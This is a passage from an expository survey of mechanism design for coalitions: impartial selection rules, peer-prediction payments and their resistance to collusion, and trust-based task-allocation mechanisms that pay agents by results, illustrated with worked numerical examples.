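Ron Holzman and Hervé Moulin reached a similar result from two modest requirements. In their model, each agent nominates exactly one other for a single place. An agent whom all the others nominate should win (positive unanimity), and an agent whom nobody nominates should not (negative unanimity). No impartial rule without randomness satisfies both. If agents may nominate any number of others, *Impartial Selection with Additive Guarantees via Iterated Deletion* (2022) shows that no such rule can meet even the weaker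 requirement that the winner have at least one nomination whenever all the others nominate some agent.

The conflict disappears if the number of places can vary. Under a rule by Tamura and Ohseto, which Olckers and Walsh describe, all agents tied for the lead win. If one agent leads by a single nomination, any runner-up that nominated the leader wins too, so it has no reason to withhold that nomination. With at least four agents, this rule meets both of Holzman and Moulin's requirements. But if five agents nominate one another in a ring, all five win, and changing one nomination can cut the number of winners to two. A coalition with a fixed number of jobs to fill could not use such a rule.

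### Random rules and their guarantees

Randomness allows a rule to fill a fixed number of places impartially. The random partition rule of Alon and colleagues works as follows:

1. Assign each agent at random to one of m groups.
2. Divide the k places among the groups as evenly as possible, drawing lots for any left over.
3. Within each group, choose the agents with the most nominations from *outside* the group.
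4. If a group has too few agents to fill its places, fill the rest at random from the agents not yet chosen.

An agent's nominations count only in groups other than its own, so they cannot affect whether it gets a place. However, this means that nominations within groups do not count. In an example with six agents and two places, the rule chooses a pair with four nominations in total, when the best pair has five.

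With two groups, the rule guarantees on average at least a quarter of the best possible total. For a single place, the most popular agent's group gets the place half the time, and on average half of that agent's nominations come from the other group. With about ∛k groups, the guaranteed share approaches 100% as the number of places, k, grows, because each group is likely to receive close to its fair share of the best agents.

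Fischer and Klimm (2013), in *Optimal Impartial Selection*, doubled the guarantee for a single place to one half. Their permutation rule goes through the agents one at a time in random order, keeping one as the current candidate. For each new agent, it counts only nominations from agents earlier in the order, excluding the current candidate. If the new agent has at least as many as the candidate, it replaces the candidate. The rule uses the nominations an agent makes only after that agent can no longer win.

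On average, half of the most popular agent's nominations come from agents earlier in the order. The winner always has at least as many nominations from earlier agents as anyone else, so its expected total is at least half the most popular agent's total.

No impartial rule can guarantee that it will choose the agent with the most nominations more than half the time. If two agents nominate each other, one of them has at most an even chance of selection. If that agent withdraws its nomination, it becomes the only agent with a nomination, but its chance stays the same because the rule is impartial.

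This worst case involves very few nominations, and the guarantee is higher under other conditions. *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (2023) proves that the permutation rule guarantees two thirds if every agent nominates exactly one other. Its guarantee approaches three quarters when the most popular agent has many nominations, according to *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (2014).

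Outside information can help too. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2025), in *Impartial Selection with Predictions*, give the rule a forecast of which agents will have the most nominations. For a single place and one nomination per agent, they put the predicted winner last in the order, where all its nominations count. This guarantees the maximum if the forecast is right and half of it if the forecast is wrong. For three places, with any number of nominations per agent, one version guarantees 83% of the maximum with a correct forecast and 53% with a wrong one, while another guarantees 100% and 35%. The best earlier rule, which used no forecast, guaranteed 60%.

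A coalition might use an existing reputation score as the forecast, but the rule stays impartial only if the candidates cannot influence that score. If the score comes from the candidates' own earlier reports, a candidate can raise its chances by slandering a rival in those reports.

### Friends, enemies and colluding pairs

As with impartial division, an agent can still help a friend or hurt an enemy without making itself worse off. Under the random partition rule, for example, it can nominate an unreliable friend in another group.

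Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński (2025), in *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies*, ask when a rule can also prevent false reports about friends and enemies. In their model, a centre has one place to fill, and every agent knows which of the others are suitable. Each agent most wants the place for itself, then for a friend, then for someone it is neutral towards, and least for an enemy.

If the centre knows who is neutral towards whom, it can rely on neutral reports alone. It draws lots among the agents approved by everyone neutral towards them. The exact rule adjusts the odds so that nobody's report can affect a friend's or an enemy's chances. Reporting honestly is then a best choice whatever others do. If every two agents also have at least one neutral agent in common, the rule always picks a suitable agent when there is one.

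If the centre does not know these relationships and there are at least four agents, no rule achieves both. Bloch and colleagues therefore compare two weaker rules under which honesty is still a best choice. The first picks an agent at random and gives the place to one of that agent's friends, choosing a suitable friend if there is one. If each agent is suitable with probability 0.5, this rule selects a suitable agent 88% of the time (1 − 0.5³) when everyone has three friends, but only 50% of the time when everyone has one, which is no better than a lottery. The second picks two agents at random and lets the rest vote between them. It selects a suitable agent at most 75% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of the two is suitable.

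Agents can also trade favours. Alon and colleagues proved that a rule that prevents even pairs of agents from both gaining by a joint lie can do little better than choosing at random. With 20 candidates and four places, a random choice guarantees 20% of the best total on average, and no such rule can guarantee more than 4/19, or about 21%.

*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) cites an analysis of a US National Science Foundation pilot scheme in which grant applicants reviewed one another's proposals. The analysis concluded that as few as two colluding applicants could do significant harm.

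### How well nominations suit coalitions

Most work on impartial selection assumes that agents care only about whether they themselves are selected. Members of a coalition, however, have to work together and share the result, so they also care who else is selected. This can encourage honesty, because an agent that expects to be selected wants reliable partners and has a reason to nominate them. It can also encourage dishonesty if the agent would rather work with a friend or keep out a capable partner it dislikes.

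How a coalition divides its gains can also restore the motive for slander. In the mechanism of Blankenburg and colleagues, B could raise its pay by lowering C's score even when B was certain to get the job. An impartial selection rule would not prevent this if the same reports later determined the members' shares. Even without this motive, impartiality only makes an agent indifferent between honesty and lying, so a centre may want to pay agents for honest reports.

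The number of nominations may also be the wrong thing to maximise. Suppose a project needs one programmer and one designer. Two programmers have six and five nominations, and the best designer has four. The two programmers have the most nominations of any pair, but they cannot complete the project. The first programmer and the designer can, although their ten nominations are only 91% of the maximum. A guarantee about nominations is therefore weak evidence of a coalition's value when its members need different skills.

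A centre could fill each role separately, with designers choosing the programmer and programmers choosing the designer. Nobody votes in a contest they could win, so this method is impartial without random grouping. It works only if agents can judge work outside their own field, and the people best able to judge a programmer are usually other programmers. It would also miss a programmer and a designer who are unremarkable separately but excellent together.

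## Paying reporters by how their reports compare with others'

A centre that wants to pay witnesses for honest reports usually cannot check whether a report is honest. If a client says that contractor B did bad work, the centre can only compare this with what B's other clients say. Peer prediction is the general name for methods that pay witnesses according to such comparisons.

Paying reporters only for agreement does not ensure honest reports. Suppose good contractors do satisfactory work 90% of the time and bad ones 15% of the time, and B's record makes everyone 95% sure that it is good. A client whose job goes badly becomes less sure, but still thinks there is a 67% chance that another client was satisfied. If the centre pays $1 for matching reports, this client expects to earn more by falsely reporting good work.

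### Scoring a prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) avoids this problem by turning each report into a prediction. The witness only says what it saw. From this report, the centre uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely a second witness is to report good work, then scores this prediction against the second witness's actual report.

The score must follow a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives a forecaster its highest expected score when the forecast matches its true belief. One such rule is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Another is the quadratic rule. If the forecast gives probability g to a good report and 1 − g to a bad one, the quadratic score is

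2 × (probability given to the actual report) − g² − (1 − g)².

Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, use the example of a plumber who is good with probability 0.8, with the same 90% and 15% success rates as above. Let B be this plumber. A witness who sees good work becomes 96% sure that B is good, and expects a second witness to see good work with probability 0.96 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.15 = 0.87. For a witness who sees bad work, the figures are 32% and 0.39. The quadratic rule then gives these scores:

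| First witness's report | Predicted chance of a good report | Score if the second report is good | Score if it is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.87 | 0.966 | −0.514 |
| Bad | 0.39 | 0.256 | 0.696 |

Suppose the second witness is honest. If the first saw good work, it expects a payment of 0.87 × 0.966 − 0.13 × 0.514 = 0.77 from reporting honestly and 0.31 from lying. If it saw bad work, it expects 0.52 from honesty and 0.06 from lying. Lying reduces the expected payment by 0.46 in both cases. With two possible reports, the quadratic rule always makes this loss 2d², where d is the gap between the two predictions, here 0.87 − 0.39 = 0.48.

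The method is therefore incentive-compatible as long as the other witnesses are honest. The centre can multiply all scores by a positive number or add a constant without changing this. With three or more witnesses, the centre can also balance its budget by making each witness fund the score of another witness whose score their own report cannot affect. Equally well-informed witnesses then gain nothing on average, and some will lose, so Miller and colleagues suggest collecting deposits in advance or excluding anyone who refuses to pay.

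The calculation assumes that B's quality is fixed. If B chose whom to serve well, one client's experience might reveal little about the next client's, and comparing their reports would then give them little incentive to be honest.

### When everyone says the same thing

Honesty is one of several equilibria. If the second witness always reports good work, the first earns 0.966 by doing the same and 0.256 by reporting bad work, so everyone saying "good" is also an equilibrium. It pays more than honesty, which earns 0.71 on average, and nobody has to look at B's work. Everyone saying "bad" is an equilibrium too, with a payoff of 0.70.

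Jurca and Faltings had proved in earlier work that at least one dishonest equilibrium always pays more than honesty when there are two possible reports and the centre compares each witness with only one other. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes a later modification that makes honesty pay strictly more than any other equilibrium, but the centre must still know the witnesses' shared prior beliefs exactly.

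Experimental results differ on how often people settle on such equilibria. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites one study as compelling evidence of a real problem and another in which the problem did not appear. The second study offered many possible answers, which made it harder to coordinate on one.

### Payments that resist collusion

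Jurca and Faltings search for the cheapest suitable payments by linear programming, which minimises a cost subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the payments for a good or bad report, which depend on how many of the other witnesses report good work. The constraints are that no payment is negative and that a witness expects to earn at least Λ more by reporting honestly than by lying, whatever the witness saw.

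In the plumber example with a margin of $1 and one other witness, the centre pays $1.54 if both reports are good, $2.62 if both are bad and nothing if they differ. An honest report costs $1.41 on average. The quadratic rule, with a constant added to avoid negative payments, would cost $2.66 for the same margin. Comparing each report with three others lowers the minimum cost to $1.15.

These cheapest payments reward only unanimous reports, which gives everyone a reason to say the same thing. With at least four witnesses, the centre can instead pay for a report when all but one of the others agree with it. In the example, a good report earns $6.29 if exactly two of the other three are good, and a bad report earns $12.37 if exactly two of the other three are bad. If everyone says "good", nobody earns either amount, so a tiny reward for dissent is enough to make someone dissent. An honest report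 now costs about $1.82. In another version, which costs about $1.30, everyone saying the same thing is still an equilibrium but pays less than honesty.

The results depend on how many witnesses can collude and what they can do together. In the last two rows of the table, the witnesses outside the colluding group report honestly.

| Who can collude | How they collude | What payments can achieve |
|---|---|---|
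| Everyone | All follow the same strategy, without side payments | Make honesty the only equilibrium of this kind |
| Everyone | They agree on different strategies before seeing B's work, without side payments | Ensure that any other equilibrium leaves some colluder worse off than honesty |
| Everyone | They agree on reports after seeing B's work | Cannot make honesty strictly better than lying |
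| Everyone | They make side payments | Cannot prevent collusion |
| Some | They follow different strategies, without side payments | Make honesty the colluders' only equilibrium |
| Some | They make side payments | Make honest reporting the most profitable choice for the group as a whole |

The third row has a short proof. A witness that knows the other reports also knows what each report it could make would earn. If reporting "bad" pays more, it does so whether the witness saw good work or bad.

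When only some witnesses collude, the payments can sometimes make honesty each colluder's best choice, whatever the other colluders report. This is impossible if more than half collude. In the plumber example with four witnesses, protecting against two colluders only raises the average cost of a report from $1.15 to $1.25. In 5,000 randomly generated problems with 5 to 25 witnesses, protection cost almost nothing when less than a third of the witnesses colluded, but its cost rose exponentially as that share grew larger.

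Side payments make protection more expensive because colluders can compensate a member who loses by lying. In theory, one honest witness is enough to deter all the others, but in simulations the cost rose exponentially once more than half of the witnesses colluded. The centre must also decide in advance how large a group to guard against. A scheme designed for a large group can fail against a smaller one, although Jurca and Faltings doubt that this matters much in practice.

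### Comparing reports on many agents

All these payments require the centre to know the probabilities in the example. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, remove this requirement by using reports on several tasks. They pay two witnesses for agreeing on the same task and subtract the agreement expected by chance, which they estimate from the witnesses' reports on different tasks.

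Suppose witnesses judge many contractors like the plumber. Two honest reports match 80.5% of the time when they are about the same contractor and 62.5% of the time when they are about different contractors. The average reward is the difference, 0.18. If witnesses always say "good", their reports match every time in both cases, so they earn nothing.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that making an effort and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more. The proof applies when each task has two possible reports and witnesses who make an effort are right more often than not. If there is any chance that each task has a trustworthy witness, honesty is essentially the only equilibrium, even if the centre doesn't know who that witness is.

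Ratings with more than two grades give witnesses another way to inflate their pay. If two witnesses grade contractors from 1 to 5, one who would give a 1 often expects the other to give a 2. Both can raise their pay by reporting 1 whenever they would honestly give a 1 or a 2. Shnayder and colleagues prevent this by counting two grades as a match whenever one witness giving the first makes the other witness more likely than usual to give the second. No combination of strategies then pays more than honesty, and any strategy that ignores what the witness saw pays strictly less. Strategies that use this information may still pay as much as honesty, so the guarantee is slightly weaker than the one for two possible reports.

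They checked whether this change was needed using 325,523 assessments that students in online courses made of one another's work. The condition under which simple matching is safe held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. If the centre doesn't know which grades tend to occur together, it can learn this from the reports, using half of the tasks to set the scoring for the other half. The scoring is then only approximately incentive-compatible, and the number of tasks needed grows with the cube of the number of grades.

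Both methods treat tasks as interchangeable before anyone examines them, but published reputation scores distinguish contractors in advance. Suppose 80% of contractors have high scores, and every witness reports "good" for those and "bad" for the rest. Two witnesses' reports then always match when they are about the same contractor and match 68% of the time when they are about different ones. Each witness earns the difference, 0.32, which is more than the 0.18 from honesty, and the reports only repeat the existing scores. Shnayder and colleagues discuss the general problem that witnesses can coordinate on a signal other than the intended one. They mention random checks against the truth as a remedy. The centre could also hide the scores until the reports are in, but witnesses may remember them.

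The earlier guarantees concern average payments. They can fail in partner selection if a witness wants its total to pass a threshold, since it may then accept a lower average for a better chance of passing. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) therefore looks for rules under which honesty gives a witness at least as good a chance of reaching any threshold as dishonesty does.

In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Yu (2026) proves a similar property for witnesses who rank agents instead of rating them. The centre pays a witness for each pair of agents that the witness puts in the same order as one randomly chosen peer does. If the witness ranks three contractors B, C, D and the peer ranks them B, D, C, they agree on two pairs out of three. In tests on artificial rankings and a dataset of sushi preferences, honesty shifted the distribution of payments upwards. The guarantee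 that honesty beats other joint strategies covers only strategies that do not depend on how the ranked items are labelled, so it does not cover an agreement to put a particular rival last.

### When a witness gains by lying

Shnayder and colleagues point out that peer prediction assumes witnesses care about reports only because of the payments. Rivals for a place in a coalition also care about who gets it. Suppose the place is worth G to contractor C, and C can raise its own chance of getting it by q if it reports B's good work as bad. If the centre multiplies all scores by α, C does best to be honest only if

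α × (expected score from honesty − expected score from lying) > q × G.

Under the quadratic rule with two possible reports, this becomes

α > qG / 2d².

For example, if the place is worth $100 and the lie raises C's chance by 20 percentage points, C's outside gain is $20. With d = 0.48, α must exceed 20/0.46, or about $43. C's payment for an honest good report then varies by $64, depending on whether another witness also saw good work.

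Miller and colleagues also propose scaling up the scores, and Jurca and Faltings can do this by setting their margin Λ at $20. With one other witness for comparison, the centre then pays 20 × 1.41, or about $28, for an honest report. Because the centre may not know which witnesses are rivals, it has to offer them all the same terms. With ten witnesses, it would pay about $280 to protect the choice for a place worth $100. With balanced payments, the centre would avoid this cost, but the witnesses would bear the risk.

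The required scale also depends on what everyone already believes about B. In the table, the success rates stay at 90% and 15%, and only the initial probability that B is good changes.

| Certainty that B is good | Gap d between predictions | Smallest α per $1 of outside gain | Average cost per $1 with the cheapest payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.48 | 2.2 | $1.41 |
| 95% | 0.23 | 9.9 | $1.82 |
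| 99% | 0.06 | 148 | $4.11 |

When B already has an excellent reputation, a single good or bad result hardly changes what a witness expects others to report. A witness who lies therefore loses little money unless the payments are very large. One false report also does less damage to a long record, so q may fall as well. But in a close contest, even a small change in B's score can decide who gets the place.

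An impartial selection rule makes q zero, so the payment only has to exceed what C could gain in other ways, such as by helping a friend or getting a larger share of the gains later. If the centre can observe how a task turned out, it can base payments on that result instead of on other reports.

### Witnesses from the same coalition

Former members of a coalition are often the best-informed witnesses about one another, but also the most likely to collude. They know one another, can talk before they report, and can reward a favourable report with an invitation to a later coalition, which serves as a side payment.

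Dasgupta and Ghosh rule out collusion by assuming that witnesses do not know whose reports the centre will compare with theirs. If B has worked in only one coalition, with four members, its three former partners know that their reports will be compared with each other's. They can agree on what to report after seeing B's work, so no payment based only on their reports can make honesty strictly better than lying.

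The centre can look for witnesses from B's other coalitions and, as Miller and colleagues suggest, choose whom to compare only after everyone has reported. In Jurca and Faltings's simulations, protection was cheap when fewer than a third of the reports came from any one group. To stay in that range with coalitions of four, B must have worked in at least four of them, with different partners each time. This gives twelve witnesses, three from each coalition, but an agent with a short record cannot meet the condition.

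Reports from different coalitions may also predict one another poorly, because B may work well with one group and badly with another. If this halves the gap d, the quadratic rule needs payments four times as large to offset the same outside gain. Comparing reports within a coalition keeps the gap wide, but members may agree partly because they share a mistake, such as blaming B for a failure that another member caused. A member who knows that its partners blame B then has a reason to repeat the accusation even if it saw B do good work.

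## Paying members by what the coalition achieves

A centre that can see whether a task succeeded can pay agents according to the result instead of comparing their reports. Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues (2009) designed such a mechanism in *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation*, for agents that report on one another's reliability as well as their own. The paper develops the mechanism in steps, starting with an auction that fails.

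A film company has a rendering task worth 300 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Three contractors could do it. Each privately knows its probability of success and its cost, which it bears whether or not the task succeeds.

| Contractor | Cost | Probability of success | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 2 | 150 | 0.9 | 120 |
| 3 | 200 | 1 | 100 |

In a second-price auction, the next-best offer sets the winner's price. Here, the company would hire the contractor that claims the highest expected gain and pay it the expected value of its work minus the expected gain from the best alternative. If everyone is honest, contractor 2 wins and receives 0.9 × 300 − 100 = 170, for a profit of 20.

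But contractor 1 can claim to be certain of success. Its expected gain then appears to be 200, so it wins and receives 300 − 120 = 180. It profits by 80 even if it fails, while the company pays 180 for work worth 150 on average. Second-price auctions usually encourage honesty because a bidder's own claim doesn't affect the price. Here it does, because the company uses the winner's claim to value the work.

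### Waiting for the result

Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008), in *Fault tolerant mechanism design*, replace the claimed value with the actual one. After the task is over, the winner receives

value of the task (if it succeeded) − expected gain from the best other contractor.

If contractor 1 tells the same lie under this rule, it receives 180 if it succeeds and pays 120 if it fails. That averages 30, and the work costs it 100, so it expects to lose 70. If contractor 2 is honest, it receives 200 if it succeeds and pays 100 if it fails. That averages 170, and after its costs it expects the same profit of 20 as before.

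In general, the winner expects to earn its own true expected gain minus the expected gain of the best alternative, as reported by the others. A contractor therefore profits from winning only if its true expected gain is higher than any the others report, so honesty is its best choice whatever they report. The choice between the two builders with success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 followed this rule, without costs.

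The rule also gives the winner a reason to do the work. Contractor 2 could save 150 by doing nothing, but it would lose an expected payment of 0.9 × 300 = 270. Contractors paid in advance, as in the mechanism of Blankenburg and colleagues, lack this incentive.

The drawback is that the winner bears all the risk. The company ends up with 100 whether the task succeeds or fails, but contractor 2 loses 250 if it fails. A small firm might reasonably refuse such a contract. Porter and colleagues say they do not know how to minimise this risk in general.

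### When agents report on one another

Porter and colleagues ask each agent only about itself, which isn't enough if agents disagree about what counts as success. In Ramchurn and colleagues' example, one contractor believes its images are good enough for a feature film, but the company disagrees. The company therefore asks all the agents about one another and combines their answers into trust values.

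Their next example has two agents, no costs and a task worth 1. The trust value is the average of the two reports.

| | Report on agent 1 | Report on agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From agent 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| From agent 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Trust value | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Agent 2 should get the task. Suppose the company uses the payment rule of Porter and colleagues, and ignores the winner's own reports when it calculates the value of the alternative. If agent 1 reports 0 about agent 2, agent 2's trust value falls to 0.3 and agent 1 wins. Without agent 1's reports, the only evidence about agent 2 is its own report of 0.6. Agent 1 therefore pays 0.6 for a task it completes with probability 0.7. It expects to gain 0.1, whereas it would have gained nothing by reporting honestly.

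The right price would be 0.8, the expected gain from giving the task to agent 2, but the company can't calculate this without knowing agent 1's true opinion of agent 2. Using agent 1's report instead would make matters worse, because the slander would cut the price to 0.3 and raise agent 1's expected gain to 0.4.

### Paying everyone for the result

Ramchurn and colleagues solve this problem by giving every agent a stake in the result, including those that don't get the task. For a single task, each agent receives

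value of the task (if it succeeded) − costs of the other agents − a constant.

The agent's own cost does not appear because the agent bears it directly. The constant can differ between agents and can depend on what the others report, but not on the agent's own report.

To see why honesty is best, suppose the centre gives the task to some agent k. After its own costs, every agent then expects to receive k's probability of success times the value of the task, minus k's cost, minus a constant of its own. This is the group's total expected gain minus a number the agent cannot influence. An agent's report therefore affects its payoff only by changing who gets the task, and the agent wants the task to go to whoever produces the largest total gain. The centre uses the reports to choose by the same standard, so by lying, an agent can only move the centre away from the choice the agent itself would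 make.

In the two-agent example, let the constant be 0.6 for both agents. Each agent then receives 0.4 if the task succeeds and pays 0.6 if it fails. With honest reports, agent 2 does the work and each agent expects 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. If agent 1 slanders agent 2 and does the work itself, the probability of success drops to 0.7 and agent 1 expects only 0.1, so it now does better by reporting honestly and letting the more reliable agent do the work.

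Ramchurn and colleagues chose 0.6 for a case where all opinions lie between 0.6 and 0.8. The task then always has at least a 60% chance of success, so nobody expects to lose by taking part. On average, the company pays the two agents a total of between 0 and 0.4 and keeps the rest of the value.

The proof assumes that an agent judges the chance of success by combining its own true opinion with the others' reports, which it takes as true. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others report. If agents do not take the others' reports as true, honesty is best only if the others are honest.

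The difference matters when an agent lies. Suppose agent 2 wants to avoid the work and reports 0.2 about itself instead of 0.6. Its trust value falls to 0.6 and the task goes to agent 1. If agent 1 recognises the lie, it knows that agent 2 would succeed with probability 0.8. Agent 1 can then report its own reliability as only 0.2, which lowers its trust value to 0.5, sends the task back to agent 2 and raises agent 1's expected payment by 0.1. Ramchurn and colleagues consider it natural to assume that reports are true when the history of dealings is public, as on eBay. But a centre worried about manipulation can safely rely only on the weaker guarantee.

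*Trust-based mechanism design* (Dash, Ramchurn and Jennings, 2004) presented an earlier version of the mechanism and described it as incentive-compatible. The 2009 paper, which all three also worked on, acknowledges that the earlier version gave agents strong incentives to exaggerate probabilities of success, because its payments did not depend on whether the task succeeded.

### Many tasks and the cost of computing

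The full mechanism handles many clients and tasks at once. Each agent receives the realised value of all the other agents' completed tasks, minus the others' costs and its own constant. The proof is the same, but the centre must find the best assignment of all the tasks, which is harder than in an ordinary auction because the value of a task depends on who performs it. With 20 clients who each want the same five tasks and 15 agents who can do any of them, there are 20 × 15⁵, or about 15 million, ways to match a client's request with performers.

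Ramchurn and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Their program could handle about 50 agents and six tasks within a minute. With 20 clients and 15 performers, the worst cases took 34 seconds for five tasks, 40 minutes for eight and three days for ten. The centre also has to repeat the calculation with and without each agent's reports to set the payments.

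These times come from 2009 software, but the steep growth with the number of tasks is a property of the problem. A centre that used an approximate solution might no longer be able to guarantee honesty, because an agent might lie to steer it towards a better solution. A safer shortcut is to limit the options in advance, for example by allowing only small coalitions, and find the exact best choice among those. Honesty remains an equilibrium because the agents and the centre still agree on what to maximise.

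### Which trust formulas keep agents honest

So far, the mechanism has combined reports by averaging them. Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings (2015), in *Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty*, ask which other formulas would provide the weaker guarantee that honesty is best if everyone else is honest. They find that the mechanism provides this guarantee for all possible opinions and valuations if and only if both the trust formula and the agents' valuations are multilinear.

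A trust formula is multilinear if the trust value follows a straight line as one agent's report moves from 0 to 1 while the others stay fixed. For any report r, this means that

trust value at r = r × (trust value at 1) + (1 − r) × (trust value at 0).

The table tests four formulas on three reports, two of which stay at 0.6 and 0.8 while the third varies.

| Formula | Third report is 0 | Third report is 1 | Halfway between these values | Actual value at 0.5 | Multilinear? |
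|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.63 | Yes |
| Product | 0 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Median | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | No |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | No |

An average with fixed weights passes, even if the weights are unequal, because each report adds a fixed multiple of itself. A product passes because the other reports act as a constant multiplier. The median stays constant as one report varies over part of its range and changes with that report over the rest, so its graph has corners.

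The formulas that best withstand a few liars are among those that fail. A trimmed mean fails because it has corners, as the median does, and a filter that discards outliers fails because a report stops counting once it moves too far from the others. A centre that adds one of these defences to a payment scheme cannot assume it will get the benefits of both.

It is unclear how strictly to read this result. Ramchurn and colleagues stated in 2009 that the trust function could take any form, and Zhao and colleagues omit the proof of the part about trust formulas. The argument for honesty given above does not depend on the formula's shape, but it does require the formula to turn honest reports into the true probability of success, so that the centre and the agents maximise the same thing.

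The median can easily break this condition. Suppose three witnesses honestly rate D at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, and all rate E at 0.65. If the average is the best estimate, D succeeds with probability 0.7 and should get the task, but a centre that uses the median puts D at 0.6 and chooses E. One of the first two witnesses can correct this mistake by falsely rating D at 0.9, which raises the median to 0.9, gives D the task and increases everyone's expected payment.

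The two claims are also consistent if each report is the probability of a separate event, such as the witness being satisfied with the work. A report of 0.5 then means that the witness is equally likely to be satisfied or not. If the events are independent, the true probability of success is halfway between its value when the witness is satisfied and its value when the witness is not, and only a multilinear formula always gives that midpoint.

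For valuations, the condition means that agents are neutral towards the risk of failure. Someone who needs a lift to catch a flight may value a 90% chance of arriving on time much less than 90% as highly as a certainty. The mechanism pays according to what happens, so on average its payments value that chance at 90% of a certainty. Agents then want a riskier choice than the one best for the traveller. Zhao and colleagues prove that whenever a valuation breaks the condition, somebody gains by lying for some valuations of the other agents.

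### Agents that care who works with whom

Members of a coalition may care about their partners as well as the result. *Fault Tolerant Mechanism Design for General Task Allocation* (Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings, 2016) shows that payment by results still encourages honesty in this case, but agents may now lose by taking part. In the paper's example, Bob, Tom and Alice are travelling to a party, and either Bob or Tom can give Alice a lift, which saves her 20.

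Suppose that driving Alice costs Bob 1 after counting the pleasure of her company, while Tom would enjoy driving her enough to gain 1 overall. Bob would lose 3 if Tom and Alice travelled together, because he would dislike it. The total gain is 20 − 1 = 19 if Bob drives her and 20 + 1 − 3 = 18 if Tom does, so Bob should drive. Without Bob, Tom and Alice could have gained 21 between them. They now gain 20, so the mechanism charges Bob the difference of 1. Together with his cost of driving, this leaves Bob with a loss of 2, even though everyone is honest and everyone arrives.

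Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent expects to lose under the mechanism if and only if no agent dislikes an outcome in which it has no task. This condition is hard to meet in coalition formation, because an agent often suffers when two of its rivals join forces.

### Coalitions that cost more than they produce

A centre using the rule of Porter and colleagues never loses money when it hires one contractor, or several for separate tasks whose values add up. A coalition whose members need one another costs more. Suppose a project is worth 3, but only if two agents each complete their part, which they can do for certain at no cost. If either agent is missing, the project is worth nothing, so each has added 3 and receives 3, and the centre pays 6 in total, 3 more than the project is worth.

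As in Holmstrom's theorem on teams, the amounts needed to give each member the right incentive come to more than the total.

A different payment rule would not avoid the problem. Suppose each agent's cost is either 0 or 2, and only the agent knows which. If one agent's cost is 2 and the other's is 0, the project still gains 1, so an efficient mechanism must hire both and pay the first at least 2. An agent whose cost is 0 could claim a cost of 2, so it must also receive at least 2, or it would have a reason to lie. When both costs are 0, the centre therefore pays at least 4 for a project worth 3. Porter and colleagues extend this argument to show that, with two or more agents and tasks, no mechanism can simultaneously guarantee the best assignment, make honesty a dominant strategy, keep every agent willing to take part and protect the centre from an expected loss.

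If agents also report on one another, the centre can run a deficit on a single task. In the two-agent example with a constant of 0.6, suppose opinions can be as low as 0.3. The centre then has to lower the constant to 0.3 to keep every agent willing to take part. Its expected payments can then reach 1 for a task with an expected value of 0.8. It could keep the constant at 0.6, but agents with low probabilities of success might decline to take part.

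Ramchurn and colleagues propose a more precise constant. For each agent, the centre calculates the best expected gain the others could achieve without it, assuming its reports had been the worst possible. Suppose a task is worth 100 and has no costs, and ten agents have equal weight in the trust value. Everyone rates the best candidate at 0.8 and the runner-up at 0.7, and the rest are less reliable.

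- If one agent that doesn't get the task had reported 0 about everyone, the best candidate's trust value would have been 0.72. Its constant is therefore 72, and it expects to receive 80 − 72 = 8. The nine agents in this position expect 72 in total.
- Without the winner, the task would go to the runner-up, whose trust value would be 0.63 with the winner's report at 0. The winner's constant is 63, so it expects 17.

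The centre therefore expects to pay 89 for a task with an expected value of 80.

In another example, Ramchurn and colleagues conclude that the centre always profits, because the total value of the tasks exceeds the payments. But the agents in that example are the clients, so they keep the value. If ten clients have tasks worth 1 each, all opinions are 0.9 and the lowest possible opinion is 0.5, the clients gain 9 in total and the centre pays them another 3.6. The centre makes a profit here only if it owns the clients, as the film company does in the story after it splits into business units.

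The deficit disappears if the centre can check costs after the work. In Porter and colleagues' scheme, the centre reimburses each agent's costs and adds a small share of the total gain as a bonus. With ten agents and a bonus of 1% each, the centre keeps 90% of the expected gain, even if the members depend on one another. Each agent does best by being honest if the others are honest. But a lie that costs the group 100 reduces the liar's bonus by only 1, so even a small favour from a rival could outweigh that loss.

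### Why the payments do not balance

The agents cannot always cover the deficit themselves by making the payments sum to zero. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this impossible even for one buyer and one seller, if trade must be efficient and neither may expect to lose. Their proof assumes that the two valuations are independent, that each can take any value within a range, and that the two ranges overlap.

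If both valuations are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the smallest sufficient subsidy is 1/6. The expected gain from trade is also 1/6, so an outsider would have to contribute as much as the trade is expected to produce. The best balanced mechanism still preserves about 84% of the possible gain by letting the traders deal only if the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4.

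Myerson and Satterthwaite describe an earlier mechanism, by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, that gives up a different requirement. It is efficient and balanced, and honesty is an equilibrium, but some agents expect to lose. It therefore suits a coalition whose members must take part, such as the departments of a firm, better than one they can refuse to join. The centre also has to know how likely each possible valuation is, which the mechanisms of Porter and Ramchurn do not require.

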